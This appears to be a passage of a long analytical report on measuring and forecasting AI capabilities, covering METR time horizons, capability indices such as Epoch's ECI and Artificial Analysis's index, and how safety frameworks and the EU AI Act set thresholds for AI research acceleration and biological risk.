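The projection depends heavily on the choice of a hyperbola. A hyperbola fits far better than an exponential in the post's statistical test, but the test leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author says the result is sensitive to which models it includes. The projection has still held up reasonably well. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization tasks. Those people were contractors working on self-contained problems, so the finding doesn't show that models match or beat a maintainer who knows the software.

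### Work that is hard to score

METR's older tasks state what counts as success, and a program can check the answer. Kwa and colleagues rated them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, limited resources or the need to coordinate with others. The average score was 3.2 and none exceeded 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered models' success rate by about 8 percentage points. But over time, success rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the less messy ones.

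The gap can be much wider outside software. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, and a horizon of about two minutes for a model making coffee in the real world. The November 2026 update added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

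Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam uses horizons predicted from a separate capability index instead of METR's measurements, and METR checks that a person has completed every task in its original set, whereas ordinary work has no such check. More important for forecasts, Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. Four months at one company is a short record, but if this continues, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to how quickly AI takes over that kind of work.

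### Why METR trusts the slope

Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the trend than in any single horizon, because most errors affect all models in the same direction. If the tasks are too easy for AI, for example, every horizon is too long, but multiplying all horizons by the same factor raises the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Task lengths in the original set also span a factor of roughly 10,000, so whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the slope.

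Independent checks mostly agree with METR's results. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in human working times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that the leading horizons during 2025 were between one and four hours, a range in which the original set had only 14 tasks. Descriptions of the tasks were public, so companies could train on similar problems. shash42 also reproduced the exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy alone, and suspected that the logistic curve produces it almost automatically. A METR employee replied in the comments that a cruder curve also gives an exponential trend. The employee's explanation was that task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and overall scores rise at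 a steady rate. 70% of tasks solved versus 75%, the difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, then corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. This answers the objection about the curve but confirms that the trend depends on how task lengths are distributed, which is why replacing tasks could change the doubling time from 165 days to 131.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious. Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in estimating those times could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. Suppose horizons seem to have doubled five times in 18 months, or once every 3.6 months. If the newest horizon is overstated by a factor of two and the oldest is correct, there were only four doublings, or one every 4.5 months. The same error would make a forecaster start from too long a horizon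 and project growth that is too fast.

### From 27 hours to a working month

Going from a 27-hour horizon to a one-month horizon (167 working hours) takes log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that takes about 9.5 months, and it would reach one month in September 2027. If it doubles every seven months, that takes about 18 months, until the middle of 2028.

When a choice multiplies every horizon by the same factor *k*, the forecast date shifts by log₂(*k*) doubling times, as it does when the human baseline changes. The table gives the shift in months for the choices described above.

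| Change in method | Effect on the horizon | Shift at 3.6 months per doubling | Shift at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average of human times | +25% | 1.2 earlier | 2.3 earlier |
| Counting failed human attempts | +28% to +47% | 1.3 to 2.0 earlier | 2.5 to 3.9 earlier |
| Correcting the regularization | Up to −20% | Up to 1.2 later | Up to 2.3 later |
| Another success curve | Up to −35% | Up to 2.2 later | Up to 4.3 later |
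| 80% success instead of 50% | Divided by 4 or 5 | 7 to 8 later | 14 to 16 later |
| Maintainers instead of contractors | Divided by 5 to 18 | 8 to 15 later | 16 to 29 later |

The statistical choices in the first four rows move the date by about four months at most. A return to the seven-month pace would delay it by nine months. At the current pace, the date would slip that much only if METR were overstating horizons more than fivefold. The choices in the last two rows can have effects that large, but they change what is being forecast. A forecaster can avoid confusion by stating the success rate and the kind of worker.

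The doubling time matters even more for more distant thresholds. A horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, is 6.2 doublings away, which would take 22 months at the current pace and 43 at the old one. A twofold error in today's horizon would still shift the forecast date by only one doubling time.

The original forecast was that models would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. At the current pace, they will reach it more than a year before that range begins, mainly because growth sped up. No plausible correction to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon would have moved the date as much.

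Single horizons are a poor basis for revising a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Seven weeks later Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought the forecast much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to the original forecast, although it comes from harder tasks and may not be comparable. Growth from 12 hours in February to 27 in November implies a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice METR's estimate. But that calculation mixes two sets of tasks and starts from a very uncertain point, so METR's estimate deserves more weight.

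METR may also struggle to confirm that a model has reached a one-month horizon. On the January 2026 tasks, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable, even though some tasks took longer. Having three people attempt each of ten month-long (167-hour) tasks would take about 5,000 hours of skilled work, twice what METR recorded for its entire original study. If METR estimates the task times instead, the date on which a model officially reaches one month will depend partly on those estimates.

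## Capability indices: combining many benchmarks into one number

METR has to keep writing harder tasks as models improve, and models approach the maximum score on most other benchmarks sooner, often within a few years or even months of release. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number that can keep rising after models have nearly solved some of them. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks language models, builds its index as a weighted average of tests it has chosen. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead fits a statistical model that estimates how capable each AI system is and how hard each benchmark is. The weighted average is convenient for comparing models on a given day but a poor record of progress, because the tests keep changing. Epoch's index can link results from different years, but whether it shows progress speeding up depends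 on an assumption about which gains are equally large.

### A weighted average whose tests keep changing

Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October, is a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each get a quarter of the weight. FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code, has a weight of 15%, so a model that gains 10 points on that test gains 1.5 points on the index.

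Artificial Analysis's version history lists nine versions of its index between January and November 2026. By October, the firm had dropped five of the nine tests in the June version and replaced the other four with revised or harder editions. The best score fell, but the firm had good reasons for the changes, since a test that every strong model passes no longer helps anyone choose between them, and private questions are harder to train on.

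| Version | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (June 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| 4.1.1 (August 2026) | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| 5.0 (October 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

Someone who plotted these scores would conclude that AI got worse in the autumn. Scores from two versions can be compared only through models scored on both. Scores also rose slightly after a minor update in August, when Artificial Analysis changed the models that grade some of the answers. The firm now publishes a separate Progress Index for tracking capability over time.

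Changing the tests also changes the gaps between models. With version 5, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12, probably mainly because of the new tests. A developer of the open Olmo models had bet in the newsletter Interconnects that the small gap meant the index was unrepresentative of the frontier, not that open models had come closer than ever.

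The weights also affect what companies work on. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a benchmark designer who sets the weights and an AI company that responds by improving whatever raises its score. With a single test item, the best weight is

weight = value × improvability / (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

Value is how much society gains from progress on the item, improvability is how easily the company can make progress, and noise is how much the result varies by chance. If improvability equals risk aversion times noise, the item should get half the weight its value alone would suggest. An equal-weight average ignores value, improvability and noise. Haupt and colleagues measured value by which work activities workers want AI to take over or help with, and found that a standard set of language-model questions rarely involves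 those activities. They acknowledge that workers' preferences are only one possible measure of value. An index for scientists would need different weights.

### Linking models that never took the same test

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) does not require every model to take every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which assumes that

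score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

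Models tested on both the old and new benchmarks link the models tested on only one. In this invented example, the older benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Model | Older test | Newer test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – | 0 |
| Q | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| R | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| S | – | 50% | 3 |

The older test gives the capabilities of P, Q and R. Q and R also took the newer test, and their results on it give its difficulty as 3 and its slope as 1. This puts S at 3, three units above P, even though S and P have no test in common. At least two models must take both tests, because one model's results could not determine both the difficulty and the slope.

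With so few links, small errors matter. If R had scored 38% on the newer test instead of 27%, the slope would be about 1.5, and S's lead over R would shrink from 1 unit to about 0.3. The real index is less fragile because Ho and colleagues leave out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. But they think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet scored well.

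The equation doesn't fix the scale for capability and difficulty. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81. The public index uses a different scale, on which they score 150 and about 130. GPT-5 is 46% higher on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, so percentage differences in capability aren't meaningful.

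The choice of benchmarks partly determines the weights in this index, even though nobody sets them by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, and that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A single number also hides specialization. Several Claude models did better than their capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

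### The same three scores on four scales

Suppose the best score on a test rises from 90% to 95% one year and to 97.5% the next. Whether progress slowed depends on the scale used to measure it.

| Scale | First year's gain | Second year's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 2.5 |
| Log-odds | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Times the error rate halved | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds, if 98% is the highest possible score | 1.03 | 1.82 |

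Progress slows sharply in percentage points but is almost steady in log-odds, the scale Epoch's equation uses. The last row assumes that 2% of the answer key is wrong, so a perfect model would score 98%. Dividing each score by 0.98 before taking log-odds makes the second year's gain much larger than the first year's. The same three scores can therefore show progress slowing, holding steady or speeding up.

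An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as first, second and third place. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. Claims about acceleration need an interval scale because they compare the sizes of different gains.

The argument that benchmarks can only rank models starts with the logistic function in Epoch's equation, which treats a rise from 27% to 50% as equal to one from 50% to 73% on the same test. This is a modelling choice, and other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well while spacing the models differently. The equation also assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and slope. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the data would still show which models are stronger, but not by how much. Even if a scale measured success on test questions perfectly, equal steps on it might not be equal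 steps in ability at the work those questions represent. A student who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but not necessarily 50% better.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how quickly the price of a given level of AI capability was falling, using a capability scale similar to Epoch's. Six of the ten benchmarks linking the older and newer parts of the scale showed signs that some models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998) but brought the models closer together on the scale. The estimated price fall ranged from 29% to 59% a year, depending on how Zhu handled measurement error and whether the six benchmarks were included.

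Some useful comparisons need only the order of models' scores. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 index points, or four months. The four-month figure is more reliable because it depends on when closed models first reached the level that open models have now, and stretching the scale would not change that date.

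### Human time, money and prediction

One reply is to tie the scale to a quantity that already has meaningful units. METR's horizons use human working time, and Ho and colleagues found that they could convert capability into a horizon fairly accurately:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40. Steady growth on Epoch's index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in minutes, and the two charts can show the same progress. Equal increases in minutes need not be equal increases in capability. If they were, the rise in the best horizon from about 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 in November would have added more capability than all earlier AI progress, which few people would accept. Minutes do have a true zero, so it is reasonable to say that models can now do tasks more than twice as long.

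Money has the same advantage, because the amount customers will pay for a better model measures how much the improvement is worth to them, which is often what a policymaker wants to know. But prices and revenue also depend on competition and how quickly businesses adopt a product. Zhu needed a capability scale to separate the price of capability from the price of a particular model, and the results depended on how that scale was spaced.

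Predictive success is a better defence of Epoch's index. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models. If a straight line on this scale also predicts later results well, that is a good reason to use the index. Accurate predictions would not show that each unit represents the same amount of capability, because stretching the scale and bending the trend to match would produce exactly the same predictions. Forecasters can avoid this problem by converting the trend into an observable result, such as the date when a model will score 80% on a particular test.

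### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues fitted two connected lines to the best models' capabilities and estimated from the data where the lines met. The break came in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 units a year after it, or 1.95 times as fast, just short of their twofold threshold for an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

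Epoch AI ran a more thorough test in April 2026 on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to submit working code. For each metric, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier results and measured how well each curve predicted the next six months. It then added one more result and repeated the process.

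Two straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models, gave the best predictions on every metric except WeirdML. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The conclusion held for four ways of selecting the data, including one that prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, though its data covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

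Epoch states several limits. Other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test doesn't give a precise growth rate. Developers began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so it is hard to say what caused the change. The three metrics that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

That overlap also means the three metrics are not independent evidence. If designers responded to reasoning models by writing more tests of mathematics and code, the ECI would have shifted towards what those models do best, and part of its acceleration would come from the choice of tests. The acceleration also depends on the spacing of the scale. If a unit above the April 2024 level represents half as much capability as a unit below it, the index shows almost steady progress.

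The acceleration could still be useful to forecasters. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend from September 2024 would have produced a slightly low forecast for the following year. METR's later measurements allow another rough check. If we start from GPT-5 in August 2025 and apply the conversion formula, the average growth rate of 0.55 units a year gives a horizon of about 38 hours in November 2026, and the faster rate of 0.69 gives about 72 hours. METR measured 27 hours, on a new set of tasks. The slower rate came closer, but the conversion is too uncertain for this to be strong evidence against the acceleration.

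In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's benchmark trend uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR's figure is higher than one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. "Twice as fast" is a ratio of two slopes, so it is the same whether the scale puts GPT-5 at 2.65 or 150, but it would change if the scale were stretched at the top.

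### New reference scores and new competitors

Indices also change when their reference scores do. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's index, has no maximum score. It uses Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Artificial Analysis converts a rating into a test score with

test score = (Elo − 500) / 2,000

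and limits the result to between 0 and 1. An extra 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. (In October, the top two models were 1 point apart.) The firm freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so newcomers don't shift the older scores, but it may update the reference values as models improve. If it changed the 2,000 to 2,500, a model rated 1,500 would lose 1.5 index points for the same work.

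A scale's reference point can also change from human performance to a model's. In June, Artificial Analysis set human performance at 1,000 on another test of professional work, GDPval-AA, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,818. The firm later anchored the scale to an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600, so a rating of 1,000 no longer necessarily matched human performance.

Ranking models by their average place on each test needs no reference scores and avoids the question of how scores should be spaced, but it makes each model's result depend on its competitors. Suppose models A and B take five tests, and a weaker model, C, joins later. If C beats A on even one test, A's average place gets worse, although A's scores haven't changed.

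| | Tests 1–3 (score on each) | Tests 4–5 (score on each) | Mean score | Average rank without C | Average rank with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 68 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 66 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 58 | – | 2.6 |

Without C, A has the better average rank. C comes last on the first three tests but finishes between B and A on the other two, which pushes A down to third place on those. B now has the better average rank, although neither A's scores nor B's have changed. The order also reverses with win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins. Adding C leaves A's win rate at 60% but raises B's from 40% to 70%. A forecast that a company's model will rank first could therefore fail because a third company released a weaker one. A has the higher mean score with or without C, but mean scores depend on the scale of each test.

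### Leading on average

A model can lead an index without being clearly better than its rivals. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) examined ten benchmarks from public leaderboards, each of which ranks models by an aggregate score over many tasks. To count as superior, a model should have a meaningfully large lead that holds across most tasks and remains when any one dataset is removed. More than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one of these conditions. Outlying datasets often produced the lead, and including many tasks did not reliably prevent this. The paper recommends more modest wording for claims of superiority. The Olmo developer in Interconnects argues against averaging evaluation results at all when presenting a new model, because an average can hide one dramatically different result.

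Some tests in an average also provide almost no information about the strongest models. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected results on 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. It rated each benchmark on how well it separates models, how much room for improvement remains, and how widely developers of capable models use it. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, ranked first, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranked 140th. The average score on GSM8K, weighted toward stronger models, was about 92%, so the test can hardly distinguish between leading models.

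Like other averages, their overall rating lets strength in one component make up for weakness in another. AIME 2025 ranked 16th and Tau2-bench Telecom, a test of customer-service agents, ranked 20th, although average scores on both were about 89%. Both separate weak models from strong ones, and many developers report them, but they have little room left to show further progress. Missing results also distort the ratings. HumanEval, an old programming test, got a perfect mark on one of two measures of how well a benchmark tells models apart, but scores had been reported for only four models.

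Zhu and colleagues measure the strength of each model by its win rate, which depends on the other models with results on the same benchmarks. A company would raise its model's win rate by reporting only benchmarks on which competing models do poorly. The formula partly corrects for selective reporting by lowering the rating of models with few results, by about 17% for a model with results on 10 of 157 benchmarks. For benchmarks with no maximum score, the best result so far counts as 80 out of 100. If the best result is 1,600, a model with 1,200 gets 60, and if a new model then reaches 2,000, the older model drops to 48. To a forecaster, the older model would appear to have declined, even though nobody had changed or retested it.

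## Capability thresholds in safety frameworks and law

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of improvement, and METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Other companies and the European Union also have thresholds. Some are based on the amount of computation used in training and need no benchmark. Others are based on a passing score on a test, or on a comparison between people who use a model and people who don't. The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research mostly depend on a company's overall judgement.

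### Compute limits and Annex XIII

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, unless it can show that the model is an exception.

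This count involves no human baseline and no average, so it is easy to check and forecast, but it is only loosely related to what a model can do. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, and a model takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train this year, an equally capable one will take 4 × 10²⁴ next year and fall below the 10²⁵ limit. California's SB 53 sets its limit ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. A company whose training compute grows fourfold a year would reach the higher limit log(10) / log(4), or 1.7, years later.

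The Commission can also designate a model that is below the limit. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the types of input and output;
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities;
- its reach in the EU market, which counts as high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access;
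- the number of registered end-users.

Benchmarks are one of seven criteria, and they have no set weight, pass mark or human baseline. The Commission decides how far a large number of users makes up for a mediocre test score.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice from July 2025, which leaves more of the choices to them. Each company defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and refer to model capabilities, and adds a safety margin. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier, a forecast that depends on baselines, scales and averages.

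### An average of 1.27 that raised no alarm

Companies use pass marks mainly as early warnings. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has "indicator" thresholds, test scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls them alert thresholds. In both, a high enough score leads to closer study, and people then decide whether the model has reached the dangerous level.

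Google's February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro includes results on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems from METR. A score of 0 represents the code the model starts with and 1 represents a human expert's reference solution, so the scale compares the model with one good solution to each problem rather than with a typical engineer. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google reported that this average was still below its alert threshold, but the card gives no figure for it.

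One problem asks the model to make a program run faster. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, and the human reference solution takes 94. If the score counts seconds saved, the result is

(300 − 47) / (300 − 94) = 1.23

If it counts how many times faster the program runs, on a logarithmic scale, the result is

log(300 / 47) / log(300 / 94) = 1.60

Over five problems, that choice alone would move the average by 0.07.

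The choice of summary could matter more. An alarm based on the model's best problem would go off earlier than one based on its average, and an alarm that required the model to beat the reference on every problem would go off later. The best result is the relevant one if faster code alone speeds up a lab, but the weakest results are relevant if progress also needs skills that the model lacks.

### What counts as twice as fast

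All three companies have a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, but they set different speed-ups and measure them from different starting points. OpenAI's row shows its "Critical" level, the higher of its two levels.

| Company | Speed-up required | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times | Expected progress, and the fastest sustained progress, without significant help from AI |
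| OpenAI | 5 times, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates |

A company progressing at two and a half times its 2024 pace could be over Anthropic's threshold, only halfway to OpenAI's, and on either side of Google DeepMind's. (OpenAI and Anthropic each have an alternative test as well, which concerns an AI that can do the researchers' work itself.)

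The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July defines double the rate of progress as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, for a ninefold increase overall. Double the rate is therefore an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year. Reading "double" as an 18-fold increase would set the threshold at only 1.3 times the baseline rate (log(18) / log(9)).

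If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in the year to reach 81, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in the personal essay *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to estimate how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up labour alone has only a square-root effect, so researchers' labour would have to speed up four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times, with wide uncertainty.

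The same lab can therefore report very different speed-ups. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally put the benefit of internal models at about 12 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A threshold based on code or researchers' estimates would have been crossed long before one based on the models' progress. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

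The reference period matters as much as the measure. The current pace has to be double the fastest pace over at least three model generations without significant AI help. Suppose a company's models gained 8, 10 and 14 index points a year in three such periods and now gain 24. That is 2.25 times the average but only 1.7 times the fastest, so it falls short of the threshold. Measurement error also tends to inflate the fastest measured pace, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Acting on the first of many noisy tests to show a crossing has the opposite effect.

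Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, acknowledging in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met if AI keeps progress at 10 points a year when it would otherwise have slowed to 5. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened, but Anthropic wants to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps getting faster. That aim is reasonable, but a company in this position would depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting its own threshold.

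### METR's estimate and the number two

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best public evidence on whether Anthropic has reached a doubling. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data to measure the speed-up since October 2025. The table combines the figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) with an earlier estimate in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

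| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main benchmark estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The benchmark estimate of the ratio is slightly below two, and its interval extends well to either side. If the interval is treated as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is two or more. The estimate would clearly meet a rule that required only that a doubling be plausible, but not one that required the whole interval to be above two.

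METR's reference period starts in March 2024, so almost all of it comes after the 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024 that Ho and colleagues found on Epoch's index. Measured from the slower pace before that date, the current speed-up would be about 3.7 times (1.95 × 1.9), assuming that speed-ups on Epoch's index and Anthropic's version of it can be multiplied. Anthropic's rule about the fastest period excludes the slower baseline, so the published figure of about two is more relevant.

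The threshold also depends on the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times the old one. The policy requires only that automation plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% would easily meet that condition. The trend must also be likely to accelerate further. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

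These figures describe benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. This is a serious gap for a threshold about AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and provide much less evidence about choosing which ideas to pursue.

### Meeting a threshold in advance

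Anthropic's policy applies if the company observes or expects a doubling. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position changed over the previous months.

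The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

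The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated the day before the November filing. In it, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The two documents are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Cotra had read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

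Counting expected progress can help detect an acceleration sooner. A model's benchmark scores are available only after the research that produced it, so a rule that waits for several models to establish a new trend will always be late. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

The disadvantage is that nobody outside Anthropic can test the claim yet. As Zinner notes, the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. The official date for meeting this threshold therefore partly reflects when Anthropic changed its forecast. A forecasting question about when Anthropic crosses its AI research threshold would need to state whether a changed forecast counts.

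### What 153 novices could show

Thresholds for biological risk don't require measuring a rate of progress, but they do need a baseline. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its higher threshold concerns help to a well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of a small number of leading specialists, compared with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's threshold for novices uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Help that a 2023 chatbot could already give therefore counts towards OpenAI's threshold but is part of the baseline for Anthropic's higher one. Neither company defines "significant" or "meaningful" help numerically.

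*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) measured the effect directly by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The main outcome was completing a core set of tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.76).

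These counts are too small to give a precise estimate. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a fifth or nearly tripling it. Detecting a true doubling from 6.6% in 80% of trials would require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

Scores on single tasks are more informative, because many more people succeeded at them. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two summaries differ in direction but are compatible, because both intervals include no effect, a moderate benefit and a doubling.

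The trial neither found nor ruled out a 1.4-fold benefit per task, but a benefit of that size could compound across tasks. If someone needed to complete three independent tasks and AI multiplied the chance of completing each by 1.4, the chance of completing all three would be 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as high. The same compounding makes scores for complete answers improve abruptly on language tests.

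Whether this trial would require a company to act depends on where the threshold places the burden of proof. A company that must act only after a significant effect on the whole set would not have to, but one that must act unless it can rule out a doubling would, because the trial is too small to rule one out. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and because a trial takes months to run and publish, its results will always describe older models than the ones a company is about to release.

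### Who pays for a late or early trigger

When a trigger fires late, a dangerous model goes without the protections it needs, and most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. When it fires early, the developer spends money on safeguards or loses sales, and customers wait longer for a useful product.

Let *p* be the probability that a model has reached the dangerous level, *L* the cost of failing to act if it has, and *C* the cost of acting if it hasn't. Acting is better on average when

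p > C / (C + L)

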